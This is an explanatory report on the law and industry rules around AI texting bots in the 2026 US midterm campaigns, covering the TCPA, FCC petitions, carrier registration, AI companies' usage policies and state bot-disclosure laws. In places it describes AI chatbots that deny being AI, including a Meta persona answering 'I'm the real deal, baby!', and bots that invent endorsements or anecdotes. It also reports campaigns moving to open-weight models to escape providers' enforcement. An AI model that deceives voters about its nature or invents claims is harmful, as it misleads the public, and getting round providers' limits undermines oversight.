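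The waiver covered the whole midterm campaign. If Ruiz had been using an autodialer with consent, and Dana had replied STOP to a reminder about a town hall, the campaign would have had to stop the reminders but might have been free to keep texting her about something unrelated. Dodd Frank Update's *Trades recommend FCC revise ‘revocation rule’* (2026) reported in July that NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, had joined banking and debt collection groups in asking the FCC to reconsider parts of the rule.

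### McLaughlin and the meaning of "call"

Many trial courts used to treat the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2025 with its 6–3 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about junk faxes. Trial judges must now interpret the statute themselves. They should give the FCC's view appropriate respect, but they can reject it.

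*McLaughlin* makes the 2020 peer-to-peer (P2P) ruling less useful to campaigns. A campaign can still cite the ruling, but a judge may decide that having a person click a button thousands of times makes no difference. *McLaughlin* does not weaken *Duguid*, because *Duguid* is the Supreme Court's own reading of the law.

The decision also reopened the question of whether a text is a call. In the summer of 2025, federal judges in Illinois (*Jones v. Blackstone Medical Services*) and Florida (*Davis v. CVS Pharmacy*) held that people could not sue over texts under the do-not-call part of the TCPA. That part lets someone sue after receiving more than one "telephone call" in a year, and the judges concluded that a text is not a telephone call. A judge in Oregon reached the opposite conclusion in *Wilson v. Skopos Financial*.

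There are reasonable arguments on both sides of whether the right to sue over calls under the TCPA also covers texts. The statute defines a solicitation as a "telephone call or message," so Congress may have left "message" out of the right to sue on purpose. But nobody could have had an opinion on whether a text was a call in 1991, when the TCPA passed, and an unwanted text intrudes in much the same way. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2009, in *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster*, that a text is a call under the TCPA.

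The do-not-call rules rarely cover political texts, so the 2025 cases matter to campaigns mainly because their reasoning could extend to the autodialer rule. That rule covers "any call," and a judge who thinks a text is not a telephone call might decide that it is not a call under this rule either. Campaigns could then text randomly generated numbers without consent. *Duguid* involved texts but did not settle the question, because neither side disputed that the law covered them and the Court assumed that it did.

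### AI voices and the 2024 disclosure proposal

In February 2024, the FCC ruled against AI-voice robocalls, deciding that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the TCPA. Callers who use one must get consent, identify themselves and offer certain ways to opt out, according to Mondaq's *Federal Communications Commission Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts*. These rules apply even if the caller doesn't use an autodialer, so callers can't rely on *Duguid* to avoid them.

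In *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a "voice" must be audible under the consent rules, so written words don't count. As a result, a campaign needs a voter's consent before its bot calls her mobile phone and reads a message aloud, but it usually doesn't need consent to text the same words to numbers on a list.

In a 2024 notice, the FCC proposed to define AI-generated calls and require callers to disclose them. The rules would have covered AI-written texts as well, because the definition included the use of large language models to produce "voice or text content." The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) quoted the definition in its letter, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules*.

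A caller using an AI voice would have had to disclose it at the start of every call, while a text sender would have had to explain, when asking for consent, that the consent might cover AI-generated messages. Bloomberg Law reported that the text rule would apply to messages sent with autodialing technology. It probably would not have covered a campaign texting from a voter file, for the same reason that the existing consent rule does not.

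AAPC called the definition too broad. It might have covered a campaign that used ChatGPT to draft a script that volunteers then sent by hand. That is a good objection, because people can read the script before choosing to send it. A narrower definition could have distinguished this from a bot that texts a voter on its own.

The consultants also argued that voters who heard a disclosure would hang up before the rest of the message. They compared a candidate who uses an authorized AI copy of her voice with one who uses an ordinary recording. Neither is speaking live, but only the first would have to disclose anything. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for one-way messages. But if voters hang up because they learn that a call comes from an AI, the information evidently matters to them.

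AARP, which represents older Americans, supported the proposal because disclosure would alert people to possible fraud. Consumer Reports also supported it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted consent and disclosure to apply to AI calls that are interactive or clone a person's voice, because these are the most likely to deceive. Microsoft asked the FCC to leave texts out, arguing that consumers were unlikely to mistake an AI-generated text for a human's. That claim was doubtful in 2024 and is harder to defend now that bots hold long conversations, sometimes in a candidate's voice.

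The comment period closed in October 2024, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. A Congressional Research Service review of the agency's work on robocalls up to May 2026 describes the ruling on AI voices but no final rule on disclosing AI-written texts.

A bill in Congress, the Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications (QUIET) Act, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to emulate a human being. It would also double the maximum penalties for some violations that involve using AI to impersonate a person to defraud or cause harm. As of May 2026, neither chamber of that Congress had held a hearing specifically on robocalls. Whether the bill would help Dana depends on what counts as a robocall. If the definition required a random number generator, the bill would not cover most texting bots either.

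### The two petitions of 2026

On 4 September 2026, two months before the election, the FCC asked for public comment on a request to tighten the rules for P2P texting and another to loosen the rules for AI voices.

Joe Shields asked for the tighter rules in a petition filed on 21 May. According to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026), he wants the agency to declare a P2P system an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" only to click send on thousands of texts an hour. At 1,000 texts an hour, that person has 3.6 seconds per text, which leaves little time for judgment.

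The petition arrived just after the FCC dismissed an older version of the same complaint, NCLC's July 2020 request for a review of the P2P ruling (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions*, 2026). The legal blog TCPAWorld thought *Duguid* had largely overshadowed the request (*FCC Dismisses 11 TCPA-related Petitions*, 2026).

*Duguid* is a problem for Shields too. He has a fair point that such a click is hardly a human decision, but a system must also have a random or sequential number generator to be an autodialer, and the FCC cannot remove that requirement. If the agency granted the petition anyway, campaigns could no longer rely on its 2020 ruling, and their lawyers might advise them to get consent. Under *McLaughlin*, judges in private lawsuits could ignore the new ruling.

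On 31 August, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, asked the FCC to let anyone make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones with a prerecorded or AI-generated voice, without consent. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions the group offered: no more than three calls to a number in 30 days, an automated way to opt out, a do-not-call list for each caller, and no charge to the person called.

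The FCC can grant exemptions for calls to mobile phones that are free to the recipient, and it has done so for calls about package deliveries. Political groups can already make prerecorded calls to landlines under similar limits. Club for Growth argues that the current rules chill political speech and that AI calls would help groups reach voters in more languages.

Opponents worried about the timing as much as the technology. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation," according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), NCLC warned of deepfakes that mimic recognizable voices. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy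 and Technology told Swenson that the change could weaken a major deterrent, since the TCPA has produced large fines for deceptive political calls. Two hoaxers who falsely warned voters in 2020 that voting by mail could get them arrested were fined about $5.1 million under the TCPA.

The petition does not cover texts, but granting it would matter to campaigns that use texting bots because it would allow live AI phone calls like Ashley's in 2023. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice told Swenson that the AI in such calls could make false promises about a candidate or manipulate voters with incomplete information. Texting bots already carry those risks, and they are not subject to the consent rule that Club for Growth wants to lift for voice calls.

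Replies to the public comments were due on 19 October, and the FCC could have ruled later that month. It does not appear to have decided either petition before the election or in the month after, so AI-voice calls to mobile phones still needed consent on election day, and the 2020 ruling on P2P texting still stood.

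## Rules set by phone carriers, phone makers and AI companies

A campaign that needs no consent under the TCPA still depends on private companies to deliver its texts. Phone carriers can block them, and an iPhone can move them out of sight. If a bot writes the replies, the company that supplies the language model also has rules. Some of these rules are much stricter than federal law, but the companies enforced them unevenly in 2026.

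### Registering to send mass texts

Carriers expect anyone who sends mass texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to first register who they are and what their texts are for in The Campaign Registry. Carriers can see this information in the database, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The registry serves every kind of business, and "campaign" in its name means any program of messages.

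Political senders also have to prove their identity to Campaign Verify, a nonpartisan nonprofit. *Steps for Text Registration*, i360's guide for users of its campaign software, describes the process. Staff for Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate, would enter the campaign's Federal Election Commission number, receive a PIN at its official email address and pay $95. They would then get a token, a code that goes into the registration. A campaign with several texting vendors may need a separate token for each, according to *A2P 10DLC*, a guide from Twilio, which delivers texts for other businesses.

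Until 2026, carriers required Campaign Verify tokens mainly for ten-digit numbers. On 17 February they extended the requirement to toll-free numbers and short codes, according to Commio's *Campaign Verify Tokens for Compliant Political Messaging*. Commio told clients that the change covered campaigns that were already registered, but Scale to Win's *Phone Number Registration 101 and 2026 Campaign Verify Changes* told those with an active registration that they didn't need to submit again. Commio seems to have been right about toll-free numbers, at least, since Twilio's *Campaign Verify Token Requirement for Toll-Free Messaging Political Traffic* (2026) told political committees to add a token to their existing registrations.

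Twilio warns that a committee without a token gets the lowest sending limits and that carriers may penalize it for registering political texts as ordinary ones. Carriers filter or block most texts from unregistered senders, often without any error message, according to Raise More's *What is A2P 10DLC and why do I need it?*. A campaign could therefore pay for thousands of texts without learning that they never arrived.

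The identity check has two gaps that matter for bots. First, it is open only to candidates, parties and other political committees registered with election authorities. Prompt's *What is Campaign Verify?* lists businesses and nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code as ineligible, and some of those nonprofits spend heavily on elections. Second, the check establishes who is sending the texts but not what a bot will write in them. Senate Republicans' campaign committee said it had supplied "message samples" when it registered, according to KSL's *This new Apple iOS feature could threaten Republican fundraising*. Samples are informative when everyone gets the same text, but they can't show a carrier what a bot will tell Dana, the invented voter, about her hospital.

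### A consent standard stricter than the law

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, publishes the standards that texting companies generally follow. Under its *Messaging Principles and Best Practices* (2023), organizations, including political campaigns, should get people's consent before texting them, whether or not the law requires it. The standards are voluntary, but carriers and texting companies can write them into their contracts.

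A campaign's two main defenses under the TCPA, that it texted from a stored list of numbers and that a volunteer pressed send, don't satisfy CTIA's standards. CTIA wants each sender to build its own list of people who have opted in, and a voter file is not such a list. It also treats a text from anyone acting for an organization as the organization's own. After CTIA revised its standards in 2019, Twilio warned political customers in *CTIA's Updated 2019 Messaging Principles and Best Practices* that texts they had classed as peer-to-peer now needed express consent.

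The consent a bot needs depends on who texts first. If Dana texts the campaign and the bot only answers her question, CTIA treats her consent as implied. If the campaign texts first, it should already have her permission, and her reply doesn't count as that permission. The later invitation to a town hall could require written permission, because CTIA's description of promotional texts includes those that prompt people to "go somewhere, or otherwise take action."

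CTIA's standard on opting out is stricter than the TCPA, which may give a voter no way to stop texts sent from a list. CTIA wants senders to honor every request to stop, even from people who never consented, and to recognize requests written in everyday language. The sender may send one message confirming the request and must then stop. CTIA also tells senders not to spread their messages across many phone numbers, a practice it calls snowshoe messaging.

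Carriers do not appear to hold most political senders to the consent standard. Defend Our Courts texted 1.1 million people in Wisconsin because it thought they were undecided, and it is very unlikely that all of them had signed up for its texts. Over 10,000 of them replied, so carriers were delivering many of the texts. Senders do provide some evidence of consent when they register. Scale to Win, for example, tells clients that their websites must include a form for signing up to texts. But carriers can't tell from the form whether a particular voter signed up.

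Carriers have reasons to be cautious about blocking political texts. CTIA presents its standards as a balance between stopping unwanted texts and carrying messages that serve the public interest, including political ones. A carrier that blocked one party's texts just before an election would also invite accusations of bias. Public opinion probably isn't holding carriers back, since CTIA reported in a separate statement that 90% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans thought campaigns should have to get consent before texting.

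Federal rules don't make up for the weak enforcement. The FCC requires phone companies to vet customers who place voice calls, but according to the Congressional Research Service, carriers vet text senders on their own initiative. The FCC has also declined to require a system for authenticating the numbers texts come from, because it thought the technology needed more study.

### What an iPhone does with the first text

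Apple's iOS 26, released in September 2025, can move texts from strangers out of an iPhone's main message list. The setting is off by default, but it stays on for people who used a similar filter in iOS 18, according to Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone*.

If Dana has the setting on, Ruiz's first text goes to a separate list of unknown senders, and a badge shows that there is a new message. She can move the conversation to her main list by marking the number as known. The filter also stops applying to a sender once she has replied three times. Dana's message about her husband's cancer treatment was her third reply, so any later text from that number, even a plain appeal for money, would arrive among texts from her friends and family.

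Campaigns therefore have a reason to seek replies as well as clicks. A text that sends people to a donation page may raise money, but if nobody writes back, the next one goes to the separate list again. A bot that ends each message with a question could get three replies within minutes. When Convos launched its product, Campaigns & Elections mentioned Apple's filters as one of the difficulties facing political texting. The hardest part is reaching voters who don't look in the separate list, and a bot can't solve that because they won't see its first text. A campaign that switches to a new number also has to start again.

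Before iOS 26 came out, the National Republican Senatorial Committee estimated in a memo of 24 July 2025 that the software change could cost it more than $25 million in fundraising, as Campaigns & Elections' *NRSC* reported. The committee also put wider losses at over half a billion dollars. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 won’t actually cost political fundraisers half a billion dollars* dismissed that estimate after Apple explained how the feature worked.

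The memo relied on figures showing that 70% of small donations came by text and that 60% of US mobile devices were iPhones. Multiplying the two gives 42% of small donations at risk, but that assumes every iPhone owner used the filter and ignored the messages it caught. If one in ten did, about 4% would be at risk. Nobody seems to have published the actual proportion of iPhone owners who do.

A later report suggests that the effect was small. Six months after the release, Nicole Schlinger, whose company CampaignHQ texts voters for Republicans, found reply and opt-out rates in line with earlier ones, according to Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts*. She gave figures for phone calls but none for texts. On the Democratic side, Scale to Win's *What you need to know about the iOS 26 update*, written while Apple was still testing the software, told campaigns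 that the unknown-senders filter had existed for years without measurably affecting replies or fundraising. Both companies want campaigns to keep buying texts, but one would expect a small effect from a filter that most people have to turn on themselves.

iOS 26 also has a separate spam filter, which is on by default, as Campaigns & Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week. Here’s What Campaigners Should Know* explained. That could have done more damage, but Scale to Win's tests of the pre-release version found that it did not treat political texts as spam by default.

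### What the AI companies allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars customers from automating outreach to voters or running public chatbots for a campaign, which rules out campaign texting bots altogether. The ban covers both labeled assistants and candidate personas, even if the candidate consents. Customers also can't use OpenAI's products to write individualized campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one, or to decide which voter should get which message. Ruiz could use ChatGPT to find the most common worries in her voters' texts, but not to choose Dana for the town hall invitation.

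OpenAI allows campaigns to use its products for office work, such as internal briefings and help with a speech that a person will deliver. It says its limits on campaign use give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. On 20 October, two weeks before the election, it updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and confirmed that its ban on mass campaign messages was still in force.

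OpenAI had a similar rule during the 2024 presidential election. It did not let people build campaign applications, saying it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. In January 2024 it enforced that rule against Dean.Bot, the Dean Phillips chatbot, even though the bot disclosed that it was an AI. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, the startup that had built the bot. OpenAI cited its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating people without consent.

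Anthropic, which makes Claude, started with a similar rule and then loosened it. Anthropic (2024) prohibited using Claude to promote a candidate or solicit votes. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced that ban with narrower ones on deceptive uses and voter targeting, after users complained that the ban hindered policy research and political writing. The change took effect in September 2025, so it covered the midterm campaign. By April 2026, the company included creating campaign content among the legitimate requests in its tests, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

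Under those rules, a campaign could reasonably argue for using Claude to run a bot that openly called itself an AI and gave every voter the same information. Using Claude to choose Dana's next message based on her personal record would have been much harder to defend, because that is voter targeting.

Anthropic's next policy took effect on 12 November, nine days after the election, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids mass automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, and it requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate. A bot persona that hid that it was AI would break these rules, but one that disclosed it and had the candidate's approval probably would not. The new policy has no specific clause against personalized campaign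 messages, so future campaigns may have more freedom to tailor what a Claude-based bot writes.

Google and Meta gave campaigns less guidance. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found that Google, in its election statement, pointed to its rules against deception in search and advertising but did not discuss how it would stop people from making deceptive content with Gemini. Meta's statement had no information on safeguards for its AI models, though the license for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, prohibits disinformation. Bernard reports no rule from either company specifically about personalized persuasion or chatbots that pose as candidates.

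### Can vendors avoid these rules?

The texting vendors don't appear to have named their models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them broke an AI company's rules. If the Wisconsin bot ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's rules prohibited the whole program. If it ran on Claude, whether the program was allowed would depend on how the group targeted its texts and whether "virtual assistant" was a clear enough disclosure.

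The AI companies are in a better position to check, because a company that rents its model to a vendor receives the bot's instructions and could easily discover that the customer was a campaign. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations. In April, it tested two Claude models on 600 election-related prompts, half of them harmful requests, and each model responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. But those tests mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing misinformation. A polite, accurate text about reopening a hospital looks harmless by itself, even if the program sending it breaks the rules.

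Some evidence suggests that campaigns did not take the limits very seriously. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarized a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates had paid for OpenAI subscriptions and that campaigns were using AI to court voters despite the companies' limits. A subscription alone is weak evidence of a violation, since a campaign may use it for permitted office work.

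A vendor that wants to avoid these rules can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer then sees none of the conversations and has no account to suspend. The model's license may still forbid some uses, but the developer would have to learn about a violation from someone else. In 2024, according to The Washington Post, the group behind Dean.Bot asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models, and the bot stayed up briefly without ChatGPT before Delphi took it down.

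It is unclear whether any vendor did the same in 2026. Javaid mentions models that aKillion's clients run on its platform, and these could include open-weight ones. A campaign would probably lose little by using an open-weight model, because a bot that writes two sentences from a few pages of approved material does not need the most capable model. The campaign would still need a registered phone number to send the texts.

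## Laws on telling voters that they are texting a bot

North Dakota's disclosure law exempts text written by AI. California's law bans a narrow kind of deception and has no rule about the first message. Since 2020, New Jersey has required bots that campaign online to identify themselves at the outset, though it is unclear whether that law covers text messages. These statutes don't support Javaid's July 2026 report that campaigns in North Dakota and California had to tell voters in the first message if they were texting a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey might soon require disclosure too.

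### North Dakota's exception for text

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) took effect on 1 August 2025. It requires political communications to prominently carry the words "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" if they contain images, video, audio, text or other digital content made with AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human." The law defines AI as a machine-based system that can create such content from human-defined objectives or patterns in data, which plainly includes an LLM.

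A bot that writes as Ana Ruiz, the invented candidate, impersonates a human, but only in words. A prosecutor could argue that people see a text on a screen, and that lawmakers would not have listed "text" if text could never impersonate anyone. That argument would be very hard to win because the exception covers content "solely using artificial intelligence for text generation," which describes everything a text-only bot sends.

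The exception applies only if the AI does not create "a new impersonation of human likeness or voice." Next to "likeness," the word "voice" most naturally means sound rather than a persona's writing style, and a federal appeals court also read it as sound under the TCPA in *Trim v. Reward Zone*. Breaking the North Dakota law is a crime, and judges generally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. A text-only bot therefore almost certainly needed no disclaimer there in 2026. It would need one if it sent an AI-made picture of Ruiz or a voice message imitating her.

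The original bill would have required a label on any political communication made even partly with AI, according to testimony in the North Dakota House Government and Veterans Affairs Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025). A week after the first hearing, its sponsor, Jonathan Warrey, proposed the impersonation limit and the text exception. The exception for "text generation" covers far more than the spelling and grammar tools it was meant to protect. Erika White, the state election director, later testified that Warrey, the secretary of state's office and the trade group Tech ND had worked out the narrower wording to leave out things like those tools.

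White nevertheless told senators that the bill would require a label on AI-made text. The North Dakota Monitor's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* also described it as covering any political communication made wholly or partly with AI. Such descriptions may explain why people thought the law applied to texting bots.

The other bill in that report, House Bill 1204, could matter more for campaigns that use bots. It extended the state's crime of publishing false political advertisements to text messages, after anonymous texts on the day of the 2024 primary falsely told voters that Julie Fedorchak had dropped out of the race for Congress. The sender must know the statement is false or show reckless disregard for its truth. A campaign probably isn't guilty if its bot unexpectedly makes up an endorsement, but the case against it is stronger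 if it has already seen the bot make up several and left it running.

### What California's bot law prohibits

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the user also acts "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication" and is trying to influence a vote or sell something.

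A campaign therefore doesn't break the law just by hiding that its texter is a bot. Suppose Ruiz's persona accurately tells Dana, the hypothetical voter, that Ruiz wants to reopen the emergency room. The campaign has misled Dana about who is writing but arguably not about the content. A prosecutor could reply that if the message begins "It's Ana," the writer's identity is part of the content. If the bot, on its own, invents a mother who waited 40 minutes for an ambulance, the content is clearly false, but the campaign didn't knowingly deceive anyone.

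A person who discloses the bot is not liable. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot talks to. *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, points out that the statute doesn't define "clear and conspicuous." The statute also doesn't specify when the person must disclose the bot.

California's law may not cover text messages. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an "automated online account," and "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A private conversation between two phone numbers is not public-facing in any ordinary sense, even though a phone's messaging program is a digital application.

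The definition also requires that "all or substantially all" of the account's actions are not the result of a person. That could help a campaign whose volunteers send the opening texts. In the Wisconsin program, four bot replies in each of 10,000 conversations would have made up less than 4% of the messages. A campaign running a similar program in California could argue that people were responsible for nearly every text from its number, if someone had pressed send on each opening text. A prosecutor would answer that pressing send on a message that software filled in hardly counts as a person's action, or that each conversation should be judged separately.

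A 2025 California bill would have required bots to disclose that they were bots when they first communicated with someone, answer truthfully when asked, and not mislead people about their identity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). The bill dropped the requirement to prove deception about content and extended the definition of a bot to any "account or application" that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. Microsoft, which had asked the FCC to leave AI-written texts out of the agency's disclosure proposal, supported the bill.

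California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) passed the Assembly 77 to 2 but stalled in a Senate committee on 29 August 2025, according to the status the Legislature lists with the bill. The state's bot law does not appear to have changed since, so the first-message rule that NPR described existed in California only as a failed bill.

### New Jersey's law and its pending bill

New Jersey's existing law is the closest match to NPR's description. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019) bans using an online bot to solicit support for a candidate, party or ballot question unless the user clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot "at the outset." It took effect in July 2020 and doesn't require proof that the user meant to deceive. Andrew Zwicker, an assemblyman who introduced a bot disclosure bill in 2018, told The Philadelphia Inquirer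 (2018), "I'm very strongly opposed to using technology to hide your true intentions."

New Jersey's law also refers to an "online account," but it is more likely to cover texts than California's. Its definition of "online" includes mobile applications, meaning software used on a mobile device, and a phone's messaging program fits that definition. A campaign could still argue that the application must be public-facing. Having volunteers press send would help the campaign less, because the law's test is whether a live person "directly generated" the account's actions, and a volunteer who clicks on a template has done little to generate them.

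The pending bill, A4729, would remove most of the doubt. It defines a chatbot as software that simulates human conversation "through textual or aural communications," according to *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm O'Toole Scrivo. A chatbot that uses generative AI to tell voters about an election, or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications, would have to disclose this before delivering the content. The rule would cover nonpartisan bots as well as those seeking votes.

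The bill's definition of a candidate explicitly covers state, county, municipal and school-district offices. The summary does not list Congress, so it is less clear that a bot describing a House candidate's health plan would need the notice. If the same bot told voters where to vote, it would need the notice whether or not the definition covers Congress.

The Assembly sent the bill to its Appropriations Committee on 11 May (LegiList, *A 4729*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have gone further before the election. Other states' laws on AI in elections mostly target deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

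### Federal notices and the ban on misrepresentation

Federal election law did not apply to the Wisconsin court race, because it covers only candidates for Congress and president. For those candidates, it requires some messages to identify who paid for them, but it has no rule about disclosing AI.

The payment notice is separate from consent to be texted. A guide from Alliance for Justice (2025) advises advocacy groups to check first whether a text is allowed and then whether it needs a disclaimer. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) generally requires political committees to put the payment notice on "public communications." The notice also shows, where applicable, whether a candidate authorized the message, according to the FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022).

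The FEC's *Public communications* lists what counts as a public communication, including broadcasts, newspapers and phone banks that make more than 500 substantially similar calls in 30 days. It doesn't list text messages by name. An opening text to 40,000 people might count as a phone bank if a text is a call, but judges have disagreed about whether it is one under the TCPA. The text might also fall under a catch-all for other general public political advertising. A bot's replies are less likely to need the notice, because each is different and goes to one person.

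A cautious campaign would include the "paid for by" notice in its opening text. Adding "Paid for by Ana Ruiz for Congress" would lengthen Ruiz's message from about 110 characters to about 150, which still fits in one segment and so costs nothing extra. Dana would then know who had paid for the text, but not whether a person or a bot would answer her.

The ban on fraudulent misrepresentation has two parts. The first bars a candidate or the candidate's agent from claiming to speak or write for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, according to the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The second bars anyone from raising money by falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party. In September 2024 the FEC confirmed that both parts cover AI but declined to write new rules. Most commissioners seemed to think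 they lacked the authority for broader rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*.

Ruiz's own persona doesn't obviously break either part. It speaks for Ruiz with her permission, and the $40 it asks Dana for goes to the campaign it names. Dana knows whose campaign is texting her, even if she mistakenly thinks that Ruiz is typing.

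The ban also would not cover an outside group unconnected to Ruiz that texted voters as Ruiz without permission and asked only for their votes, because the group would be neither a rival candidate nor raising money. Scott Wiener's chatbot of Connie Chan came closer to falling under the part on rival candidates, but fraud is hard to show because the chatbot was billed as a parody.

### Three messages under the state laws

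Ruiz's campaign could introduce its bot to Dana in three ways. The table assumes that text messages count as "online" in California and New Jersey and that the bot is asking for votes in a state race.

| What the bot sends | North Dakota | California | New Jersey, 2020 law | New Jersey, A4729 if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm the virtual assistant for Ana Ruiz's campaign" | No disclaimer needed | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably too vague |
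| "Hi Dana, it's Ana Ruiz" | No disclaimer needed | Unlawful only if the campaign knowingly deceives her about the content | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| "Hi from Ana Ruiz's campaign," admitting to being an AI only when asked | No disclaimer needed | Probably lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The term "virtual assistant" is ambiguous, so using it is risky wherever disclosure matters. New Jersey's current law requires a campaign to disclose that it is using a bot, while A4729 would require it to identify a generative AI system. The shorter phrase "I'm an AI" would satisfy both.

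If a volunteer sends the opening text, the campaign could disclose the bot in that message or in the bot's first reply. New Jersey's "outset" could mean the start of the whole conversation, so the opening text is the safer place for the disclosure.

A bot that discloses only when asked informs only the voters who suspect it and ask. Even then, a bot instructed to stay in character may not answer honestly. The California Senate committee quoted WIRED's tests, in which a Meta chatbot posing as a chef replied to "Are you an AI?" with "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta pointed out that a label under the character's name identified it as AI. An ordinary text conversation has no such label unless the campaign writes one. If Ruiz's bot gave Dana that answer in California, the exchange would be good evidence of intent to mislead her about its identity, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that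 the campaign deceived her about the content of the messages.

### Penalties and enforcement

New Jersey's current penalties are $2,500 for a first offense, $5,000 for a second and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether each text is a separate offense. If it is, 1,000 undisclosed texts would cost a campaign nearly $10 million. If a whole texting program counts as one offense, the penalty is less than the cost of texting 100,000 people. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop the violation. The bill A4729 would set penalties of $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 for later ones.

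California's bot law has no penalty of its own, but Epiq, a legal services company, puts the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. The bill AB 410 would have set a penalty of $1,000 and named the public officials who could sue, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) described as adding "an express enforcement mechanism."

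In North Dakota, violating HB 1167 is a class A misdemeanor, the default penalty for that chapter of state law. Hayden Goldberg, a researcher who had studied ten state laws on labeling AI in political ads, told lawmakers that a criminal penalty punishes the sender but doesn't stop the message. Goldberg wanted candidates and public officials to be able to seek a court order, but the final law has no such provision. Lawmakers also did not adopt a request from TechNet, a technology trade group, to make the message's sponsor explicitly responsible for disclosure. Without that wording, a campaign and its vendor could blame each other if both forgot the disclaimer on an AI-made video.

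None of these laws appears to let Dana sue, whereas the TCPA lets people sue for at least $500 per illegal text. To enforce these laws, a public official would have to learn about a private conversation, probably from a voter's complaint. But voters who never realized they were texting a bot would have no reason to complain. There appear to be no reports of an official using any of these laws against a campaign texting bot in 2026.

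### Free speech and federal override

A disclosure rule forces a campaign to add words to political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. A campaign could object that the state is singling out one writing tool, since a volunteer who pastes in an answer written by staff doesn't have to disclose that. The objection would be stronger if disclosure makes voters less willing to talk. Goldberg warned North Dakota lawmakers that limits on political speech must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and suggested requiring the label only in the last 30 to 45 days before an election. The lawmakers didn't add that limit, but they did narrow the law in another way by excluding AI text.

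States can point to the notices that identify who paid for an ad. The FEC cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Citizens United* and *Buckley v. Valeo* as authority for the notices it requires. Goldberg compared AI labels to nutrition labels, which inform people and leave the choice to them. But a court could find a bot notice less important than a payment notice, because it describes how the message was written rather than who wants to influence the voter.

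The case for disclosure is strongest when the bot writes as the candidate, because the notice corrects a false impression the campaign created. It is weaker when the bot answers as "the campaign" and gives accurate polling hours. New Jersey's law treats both bots the same if they seek votes. California's law applies only to knowing deception, which makes it easier to defend in court but much harder to enforce.

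Federal law could also override the state rules. Federal campaign finance law overrides some state laws on federal elections, and a congressional campaign could argue that it also overrides New Jersey's requirement to tell voters they are texting a bot. The state could answer that this requirement has nothing to do with campaign money.

Politicians in Washington have also tried to block state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the order by itself left the bot laws in force.

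## What experiments show about AI conversation and political views

In experiments published since 2025, people who chatted with an AI about politics for roughly ten minutes moved toward its position by an average of about 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations changed opinions more than a short written message did, and recent models also did better than campaign videos and expert human persuaders. But the researchers paid participants, and most of the effect faded within months. None of these experiments involved sending an unexpected text to a voter who was free to ignore it.

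### What a point of attitude means

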